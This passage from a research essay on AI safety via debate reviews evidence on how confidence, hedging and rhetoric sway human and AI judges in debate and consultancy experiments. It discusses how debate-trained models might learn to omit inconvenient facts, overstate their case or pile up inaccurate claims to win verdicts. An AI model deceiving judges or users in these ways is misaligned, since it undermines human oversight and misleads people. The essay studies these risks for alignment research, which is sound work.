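In the economists' models, an advocate's job ends with the decision. An AI debater may go on to answer users directly, as the original proposal allows, with no opponent to offset its boldness. In the odds example, a user who heard only the evidence for A, stated confidently, would put the odds of A at 6 to 1 (86%), although the full evidence supports 67%. Users could discount the claims if they knew they came from an advocate, but people usually ask an assistant for advice rather than one side of a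 case.

It is uncertain whether a model would carry habits from debate into answering users. Debate training changes the same network that later answers them, and a model rewarded thousands of times for leaving out inconvenient facts might keep leaving them out. But models can learn to behave differently in different settings, and a debate prompt is easy to tell apart from an ordinary question. Assigned protocols might make this separation easier because someone else chooses the model's answer. In an open protocol, the model learns to exaggerate the case for an answer it chose itself, which is closer to what an overconfident assistant does.

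Developers could avoid most of the risk by using the debater only in training and never deploying it. They would train a separate assistant to match the judge's final probability after each debate, so in the odds example it would learn to say 67%. The assistant would also learn the judge's mistakes, including any bias toward confident speakers that the debaters hadn't cancelled out.

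## How people weigh confidence when nobody answers back

In consultancy, the judge hears one speaker and no opponent. Psychologists have studied much the same situation for decades by giving people advice from one source, or from two that never respond to each other, and varying how confident the source sounds. Confidence itself generally sways people when they can't tell whether the speaker is right. But some ways of admitting doubt barely make a speaker less persuasive, and some even make the speaker more persuasive.

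### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's early announcement of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), there were 24 stocks, and both advisers got the direction right equally often. Even so, two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

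Price and Stone suggested that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a surer adviser knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought the adviser had made. A judge who tries to count how often each debater has been right may therefore miscount.

Listening to confident people is often sensible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that confidence and accuracy often go together, though sometimes only weakly. But sounding sure carries no penalty in itself, which is what economists mean by cheap talk, so training debaters on the judge's verdicts could break the link between confidence and accuracy that the judge relies on.

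A 2024 replication did not support the idea that experts are more persuasive when they express some uncertainty. Karmarkar and Tormala had reported that effect in 2010, and found that non-experts did better by sounding certain. Their result would be good news for debate, because the debaters usually know more than the judge. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the original experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations. For non-experts the effect was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

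Overall, expressing certainty increased persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations, or by 0.25 when Løhre and colleagues controlled for the reason the speaker gave for being sure or unsure. This comes close to a clean test of confidence, and the effect is small. A random reader of the certain version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain version about 55% of the time. An effect this small would rarely rescue a weak case, but a model trained on thousands of verdicts could still learn to exploit it.

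### After a mistake

Confidence impresses people less once they learn that it was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with imaginary witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In their second experiment, they gave 103 participants conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first, the participants found the confident witness more credible. Then they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. Although the mistake wasn't about the accident, they now found the unsure witness more credible.

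In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that whom people believed depended on whether the witness had good grounds for being confident, not on confidence or accuracy alone. They think people start by assuming that a speaker is well calibrated, and drop the assumption when they get evidence against it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a confident witness is careful, and so is right 99% of the time when sure. The other 20% is the chance that the witness is a blusterer, who always sounds sure but is right only 60% of the time. The judge should expect this witness to be right about 91% of the time. Careful witnesses rarely make confident mistakes, so after one such mistake the chance that the witness is careful falls to about 9%, and the expected accuracy falls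 to about 64%. An unsure witness who never claimed to be right more than 70% of the time loses little credibility from a single mistake, so the judge should now trust that witness more.

Tenney's participants only had to notice one mistake, whereas Price and Stone's students had to compare many probabilities with many outcomes. Sah and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the conflicting results. They had participants guess people's weights from photographs, see an adviser's estimate, and then revise their guesses. More accurate answers earned more tickets in a lottery for $100. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure that a person's weight fell within a particular ten-pound band, and unconfident ones were 30% sure. Half of each kind were always right and half were always wrong, so an adviser's confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

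In the main experiment, which had 377 participants, Sah and colleagues also varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser had been. The scores below show how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate. Someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and changed to 165 would score 0.75.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
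| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costs one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference between the two advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, the confident adviser had much more influence, and people followed advisers who were always wrong as closely as advisers who were always right. Some of the confident adviser's extra influence is reasonable, since people who know nothing else about an adviser should give more weight to a claim made with 95% confidence than to one made with 30%.

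The results for paid feedback are more worrying. People with a confident adviser bought feedback on an average of 0.63 of the five photographs, compared with 1.58 for people with an unconfident adviser. They checked the confident adviser less, although that adviser's mistakes could do more damage. A judge in consultancy might likewise ask a confident consultant fewer questions, though participants in this experiment couldn't question the adviser.

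Overclaiming also seems to damage a speaker's reputation more than their influence. In an earlier experiment, Sah and colleagues gave all 184 participants feedback. Participants rated the credibility of advisers who were always wrong at 2.23 out of 5 when the advisers were confident and 2.84 when they were unconfident. But how closely participants followed an adviser depended on accuracy, with no significant effect of confidence. A lower credibility rating would not affect a debater trained on verdicts unless the verdict changed too.

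On the questions debate is meant for, the judge will often get no feedback on the final answer. But an opponent could still expose smaller mistakes that the judge can check, like the one Tenney's witnesses made about their day.

### Admitting doubt at little cost

A forecaster who says firmly that there is a 70% chance of rain sounds confident, even though the forecast itself is uncertain. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated a speaker's manner from the certainty of the advice in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). They ran 11 experiments on predictions about stocks, sports and weather, with 4,806 participants, according to LSJ's *confident advisers valued over certain ones*.

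Participants thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that when participants had to choose between advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. However, they disliked the word "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

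This suggests that the calibrated speech in the speed-limit example might do fairly well, since the speaker gives their doubt as a number. Someone with the same belief who said "I'm not sure, but I think it was the lower limit" would probably do worse.

People can like an adviser without following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured what people did with forecasts when money was at stake. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. For an American football game, some saw only a forecast of 45 total points, while others also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit the adviser's forecast or their own.

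Adding the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's forecast in the sports studies. The difference went this way in 11 of the 12 studies, though it wasn't always statistically significant. It didn't depend on whether the advice was good, so a range can make bad advice more persuasive too, and a debater could learn to add one just to persuade.

These experiments also differ from debate in that an adviser's doubt doesn't help a rival. An adviser who predicts 45 points and adds a range still recommends 45. In a debate between two answers, doubt about one helps the other, even if the judge likes the debater more for being candid.

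People may also tolerate doubt about the future more than doubt about facts, because everybody knows the future is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on uncertainty about facts, with 5,780 participants. In the first, some people read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

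Combining the four online experiments gave these average effects, in standard deviations:

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Figure seemed more uncertain | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the figure fell | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Trust in the source fell | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The verbal statement reduced trust more than the range did, but it also conveyed about twice as much doubt. Readers may have trusted the figure less partly because they thought it was less certain, which would be logical. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the verbal statement reduced trust in the figure by more than three times as much as the range did. The word "estimated" on its own didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either.

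The last experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and another added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the size of the range, and readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. Gaertig and Simmons found that 75% and 95% ranges had similar effects on whether people followed advice. If a judge responds to the presence of a range but not to its width, a debater has little reason to calibrate the width.

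Choosing more thoughtful judges might help. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when there are signs that the situation is very certain. However, Price and Stone found hints that people who enjoy thinking hard preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly, so it isn't clear which kind of thoughtfulness developers should look for. The forecast paper also reports that advisers can seem more expert if their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even when it is lower on average. That should help an honest debater who is sure of some points and unsure of others, although a dishonest one could imitate the pattern.

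### Answering objections in advance

Experiments on one-sided messages don't directly test confidence. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* summarises Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of 107 such experiments, with 20,111 participants in total. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that mentioned an objection without refuting it were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible.

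In the calibrated speech about the speed limit, the speaker raises two objections and answers only one. The first is that people drove less, to which the speaker replies that this wouldn't explain why deaths fell furthest on the streets with the new limit. The second, left unanswered, is that deaths also fell in the neighbouring city. O'Keefe's results suggest that the first point would help the speaker and the second would hurt, even though the second is the one that justifies the remaining doubt.

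A speaker who wants to persuade should therefore mention the objections it can answer and omit the others. The speech would look balanced, and might contain more useful information than a one-sided speech, but it would still make the case seem stronger than it is. If this carries over to consultancy, a judge shouldn't treat a discussion of both sides as a sign of honesty. The judge would need to ask which objections the consultant couldn't answer.

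### When the speaker is an AI

The advice in many of these experiments was only a sentence or two long, but an AI system can produce far more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader who argued for it. This is close to consultancy, since one speaker argues for a set position and the listener can reply.

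Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI systems beat the debaters by another 4.6 points, but apparently not by sounding more confident. They used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their advantage. Earlier research had linked another model's advantage over paid human persuaders to emphatic words, so tone may matter more in some settings. Hackenburg and colleagues measured these features of language but didn't vary them, so they didn't directly test the effect of confidence.

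Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they made it write at the length and speed of a human, it made about 12 and did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits also made the AI's messages shorter and slower. The 89% also describes group averages, which vary much less than individual conversations do.

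Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell which speakers were making things up. The correlation between a speaker's share of inaccurate claims and the listener's feeling that the speaker had lied was 0.05.

A lone consultant may therefore gain more by making many claims than by sounding confident. Length limits should reduce that advantage, but they also discourage debaters from mentioning doubts. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per reply, almost twice what Khan and colleagues allowed in their debates.

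Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, calls such experiments contrived and thinks AI persuasion has had less effect in the real world than they suggest. That is a reason for caution about applying them to elections or advertising, but it matters less for consultancy, where a judge also reads arguments about a set question in a single text conversation. The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a judge gives a verdict at the end of the conversation, when the effect is strongest.

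AI advice can also make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI system, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. More advanced models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments don't show how much AI advice harms accuracy in general.

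In the first experiment, people said they didn't know 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with prewritten AI answers that were all wrong, the figures were 44% and 3%. Another experiment also asked people how confident they were. When no money was at stake, access to AI raised their average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

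Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had access to an AI answer, but not how sure the answer sounded. A hedged answer might have left more people willing to say they didn't know, or the presence of any answer might have been enough to make them less willing. The effect was just as strong when the answer appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

Rewarding accuracy helped a little. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among people with access to AI, these incentives raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8%, and people asked for the AI's advice less often. But with the same payments and no AI, people said "I don't know" 41% of the time. Paying judges for accuracy may make them more careful with a consultant's answer, but it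 is unlikely to make them as ready to admit ignorance as they would have been without that answer.

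## Human judges when an opponent can answer

In most of the experiments on advice, nobody contradicted the confident speaker. Debate adds an opponent who can, which should make it harder to win on manner alone. Several research teams have compared human judges in debate and consultancy, and the judges have mostly done better in debate. The opponent seems to help mainly by stopping an advocate from talking judges out of correct answers. But a debater might still gain by sounding sure.

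### The evidence judges couldn't get

Michael and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2023. Their questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, but the judges never saw the rest of the story. Debaters and judges came from the same pool of 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 argued in place of the human debaters.

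| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

When people argued, debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The two formats also weren't perfectly matched, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't devise consultancy until June.

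When GPT-4 argued, having an opponent made no clear difference, probably because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, it won only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for humans, so an opponent had little deception to expose. Later models have been much better at defending wrong answers.

Michael and colleagues then reviewed every session between people in which the judge chose wrongly, and labelled the causes. Their percentages imply that there were 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies. A mistake could have several causes, and these are the main ones.

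| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge went by superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
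| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

The most common problem in consultancy was missing evidence. This fits the economists' argument that opposing advocates help by revealing facts the other side would rather hide. Rhetoric and style account for about two mistakes in each format.

However, that low figure is weak evidence that style doesn't matter. A researcher who knows the story can easily see that a vital passage never came up, but can't easily see that a judge trusted one debater's tone. The analysis also leaves out the sessions in which style led a judge to the right answer.

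Judges usually turned firmly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, though the researchers hadn't told them to punish lies as heavily as possible. This is how debate was supposed to work in the original proposal, at least against outright lies.

Consultancy also left the judges too certain. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who gave the correct answer a 95% probability would score −0.07, compared with −1 at 50% and −4.3 at 5%.

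When people argued, the average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Consultancy judges picked the right answer in 74% of sessions, but their confident mistakes lowered their average so much that, even without the penalty, they would have scored no better than by saying 50% every time.

### Whose minds an opponent changes

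The judges in that experiment had no prior opinions because they had never read the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. They screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus compared with surgical ones.

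OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. Across 448 sessions of each format, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in debate and fell from 61% to 60% in consultancy.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar questions, on ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each judge took part in only one session. The debaters and the consultant were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words per speech.

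One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The debater for the false answer insisted that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. The other debater pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976. A judge who heard only the first debater would have had to think of Concorde on their own to counter the claim.

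Among the 92 judges who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The averages don't show how judges changed their minds. The counts below are calculated from the two teams' published percentages. For the COVID-19 claims, the counts cover only sessions with mainstream judges.

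| Study and format | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Technology questions, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Technology questions, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both studies, a lone consultant corrected mistaken judges about as often as a debate did, but it also talked far more judges out of correct answers. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, and a persuasive consultant moves judges towards that answer whether or not it is correct. When an opponent was present, judges still changed their minds, but mostly towards the correct answer.

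In Rahman and colleagues' study, sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 69% in debate and from 59% to 64% in consultancy, and the difference between the formats could easily be due to chance. An opponent had fewer errors to prevent with these judges because they were harder to mislead. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they ended up right 61% of the time, compared with 40% for mainstream judges.

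Carro and colleagues' main result calls for some caution. The judges who read a debate started below 50% accuracy, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group did. After the debate, 53 of these 92 judges were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The 9-point gap in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance.

Two other groups of judges make the result more convincing. They read the same kind of debate and gave new answers before discussing it with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% among 127 judges in one group, and from 50% to 54% among 105 in the other. Across all three groups, 58 judges switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it.

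Another 89 judges answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, and 58% were right, compared with 51% on their first question. The lesson might have carried over to related questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Accuracy rose most among judges who began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Debate raised their accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the wrong answer.

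### How sure the judges became

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised judges' average confidence the most, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in debate. These figures cover only human judges and combine those who were right with those who were wrong, so they don't directly show that mistaken judges became more confident.

In consultancy, the gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy widened. Before the session, average confidence was about 6 points higher than the percentage of correct answers, and afterwards it was 25 points higher. In debate, the gap shrank from 17 points to 10. The comparison is rough, since the judges rated how confident they felt and didn't state a probability.

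Rahman and colleagues looked separately at mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the exchange. These judges became 20 points more confident on average in consultancy, compared with 10 points in debate. Across all judges, final Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that in debate and clearly worse in consultancy. They were overconfident in both formats, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

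This matters for training if the reward is the judge's final confidence, as in some of the schemes above. A consultant who misleads a judge would receive a large reward, usually larger than a debater would receive for doing the same.

Judges are more accurate when they feel sure, so developers might hope to use only their confident verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 61% overall but 75% among judgments made with confidence of at least 85, which were just over a quarter of the total. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate between people were right 88% of the time, so they were more accurate than average but still overconfident.

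Judges' confidence can also fail completely as a sign that they are right. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, fewer than half of the 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right. Earlier readers had often picked the innocent suspects in those stories as the culprits, so the judges may have felt sure because the wrong answer was the obvious one.

### Groups of judges and AI judges

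Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges are more accurate than one. When the researchers combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised accuracy after the debate to 65%, so weighted voting is worth considering.

Letting the judges talk to each other, like consultancy, made them more confident but no more accurate. In the group of 127, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

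Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debaters had less new information to offer them than to offer people.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
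| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The last three models are small and tended to favour whichever argument came first. Llama, for example, was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge that Carro and colleagues tested in consultancy, where one speaker argues unopposed, as well as in debate. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% in consultancy and by about as much in debate, so having an opponent didn't clearly help it. Its confidence fell slightly in both formats, whereas people's confidence rose. Results from AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how a persuasive speaker affects people.

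The researchers also gave AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions, to imitate people's existing opinions. With the true belief, Claude's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% in debate but fell from 92% to 75% in consultancy. With the false belief, it fell from 13% to 8% in debate but rose from 11% to 21% in consultancy. In both cases, debate moved Claude towards the belief it had been given and consultancy moved it away.

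Other models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after debate when its instructions included a false belief. The instructions may have confused some models, because the judge was supposed to answer from the assigned point of view but also change its mind if the reasons were strong enough.

In panels of three copies of Claude, a judge who disagreed with the other two often gave in. Judges who alone held the right answer were slightly more confident than judges who alone held the wrong one (81.5 against 78.7), but they gave in more often (29% of the time against 21%). The difference in how often they gave in could be due to chance, but greater confidence wasn't enough to keep correct judges from giving in. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

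Adding more judges didn't help, but using a more varied panel might. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed several models and gave each judge a different personal background, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of Claude. Since the mixed panels varied both the models and the backgrounds, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Rahman and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o judges personal backgrounds. Judges that imitated the study's human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debate when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating. Human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a background reached 69.8%.

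### Rhetoric that nobody challenged

The main evidence against relying on an opponent comes from Liu and colleagues. They had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. Both sides worked from the same facts, but in most of the debates, one side also used anchoring, jargon, long-windedness or logical fallacies.

On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The figure is half the difference between the first and last rows of this table.

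| Side using the rhetoric | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The middle row complicates the result. Compared with the plain debates, rhetoric gained the second speaker about 21 points but gained the first speaker nothing. The plain debates had only 72 judges, so it is uncertain whether the effect was really this uneven. Still, the 8.6-point average may combine a large effect in some debates with no effect in others.

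None of the four kinds of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimates were similar, ranging from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness, each based on about 75 judges. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think one kind works better than another.

The researchers also had six AI models judge each debate before showing it to people, and kept it only if the rhetoric had won over at least one model and put off none. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how much ordinary jargon or long-windedness would matter. Training would also select for successful rhetoric, and far more thoroughly, so this selection makes the experiment a somewhat better model of training than of everyday argument.

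A more serious limitation is that the opponents never responded to the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side using it and kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent couldn't object to a fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment shows that hearing the other side's case isn't enough to cancel the effect of rhetoric, but it doesn't test whether an opponent who notices the rhetoric could do so.

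It also has no consultancy condition, so it doesn't test whether the same speeches would have moved judges by more than 8.6 points if nobody had argued back.

There is weak evidence that exposing rhetoric reduces its influence. Of the 297 judges who saw a debate with rhetoric, 88 correctly identified which side had used it. Of those 88, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. But judges were asked about rhetoric after they had voted, and people may be more willing to find fault with a side they have just voted against. Judges were also poor at telling whether a debate contained rhetoric. 55% reported rhetoric in the debates that had it, and 49% reported it in the plain debates.

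Even the judges who correctly identified the side using rhetoric were hardly more accurate about the crime, at 52% against 51%. That side was right about half the time, so distrusting it was about as likely to mislead a judge as to help. An opponent who only criticizes the other debater's manner could win votes without making the judge more accurate.

Overall, judges were right about 52% of the time, and they did no better in the plain debates. This partly reflects how hard the stories were, with accuracy ranging from 72% on one to 29% on another.

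Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, against 41% otherwise. But each story always used the same speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the order may not have mattered at all.

### When the lone adviser is usually right

A real assistant is usually right on many kinds of question, unlike a consultant whose answer depends on a coin toss.

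In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant, 37% of sessions with an incorrect one, and 70% of debates. As a rough estimate, consultancy would match debate if consultants were right 70% of the time and judges responded to them in the same way (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 ≈ 70). If consultants were right more often than that, consultancy would beat debate.

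Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested advice from a more reliable source. They worried that people who know a capable model's answer will look for reasons to agree with it. This would be a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Reading the arguments for both answers might prevent it.

In one study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was correct on three of the four questions. Everyone could chat with the model before giving a final answer, and half of them first read two arguments it had written, one for each possible answer.

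People who read both arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, against 69% for people who only chatted, which is not a clear difference. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model and more accurate on the questions it got wrong, but those were only a quarter of the questions.

People who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores, by 0.046 on average, so their stated probabilities were less accurate. One possible reason is that a good case for each answer makes a question look more evenly balanced than it is. This makes people doubt many correct answers when the adviser is right three times in four.

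Readers saw two arguments with no rebuttals, so this wasn't a full debate. Rebuttals might have shown them which argument was weaker. Still, hearing both sides makes judges less accurate when one side is usually right. Ordinary consultancy experiments don't reveal this effect because they use a coin toss to decide whether the consultant argues for the right or wrong answer.

In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people researched a model's long answers online, and half of them also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

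### Two bold speakers, or one

None of these five studies varied how confident a debater sounded. Their findings about confidence concern the judges, who became overconfident after hearing one speaker and somewhat less overconfident after hearing two. Any conclusion about confident debaters is therefore an inference.

The debaters probably sounded sure in most of the sessions, because they had an assigned answer to defend. Carro and colleagues also forbade their debaters to concede. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models identify the persuasion strategies in their transcripts. The most common strategy was pointing to conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two thirds of the debates, and emotional appeals were rare. Debaters could use any of these strategies with a firm claim or a cautious one, so the counts don't measure how confident they sounded.

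The debates mostly set one confident speaker against another, and judges did fairly well with them. The two confident tones may have cancelled out, or tone may have made no difference and the opponent supplied missing facts. Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes gives more support to the second explanation, since missing evidence was the main problem in consultancy. Under either explanation, a one-sided case is less persuasive when someone presents the other side.

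None of the five teams set up a debate in which only the debater with the better case hedged. In the earlier example with odds, the judge did worst in that situation.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether a bold debater would have an advantage over a hedging one. The experiments with single speakers suggest a small advantage, and Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the mere presence of an opponent wouldn't remove it. But people turned against confident witnesses once they learned of a mistake, and an opponent is well placed to point one out. The hedging debater would have to find a mistake, though, and there may be none if the bold debater says nothing false.

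## Model judges and expressions of uncertainty

Model judges make it easier to vary how sure a speaker sounds while keeping the evidence the same, because a model can read the same answer in several wordings without remembering the earlier ones. Researchers who tried this found that most model judges mark down hedged answers, though stronger judges usually do so less. Extra emphasis doesn't help, and statements without hedging or emphasis tend to do best. In a debate, a judge may also pick the wrong side because that side argued better or because the judge couldn't check the facts.

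### What a hedge costs an answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds words of certainty or doubt to answers and counts how many of a model judge's verdicts change. It uses the 20 emphatic phrases and 20 hedges that language models produced most often, such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure". The added words don't change whether an answer is right, so a perfect judge would give every version the same verdict.

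The first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge sees a reference answer and decides whether each answer is correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Emphatic | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
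| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% |

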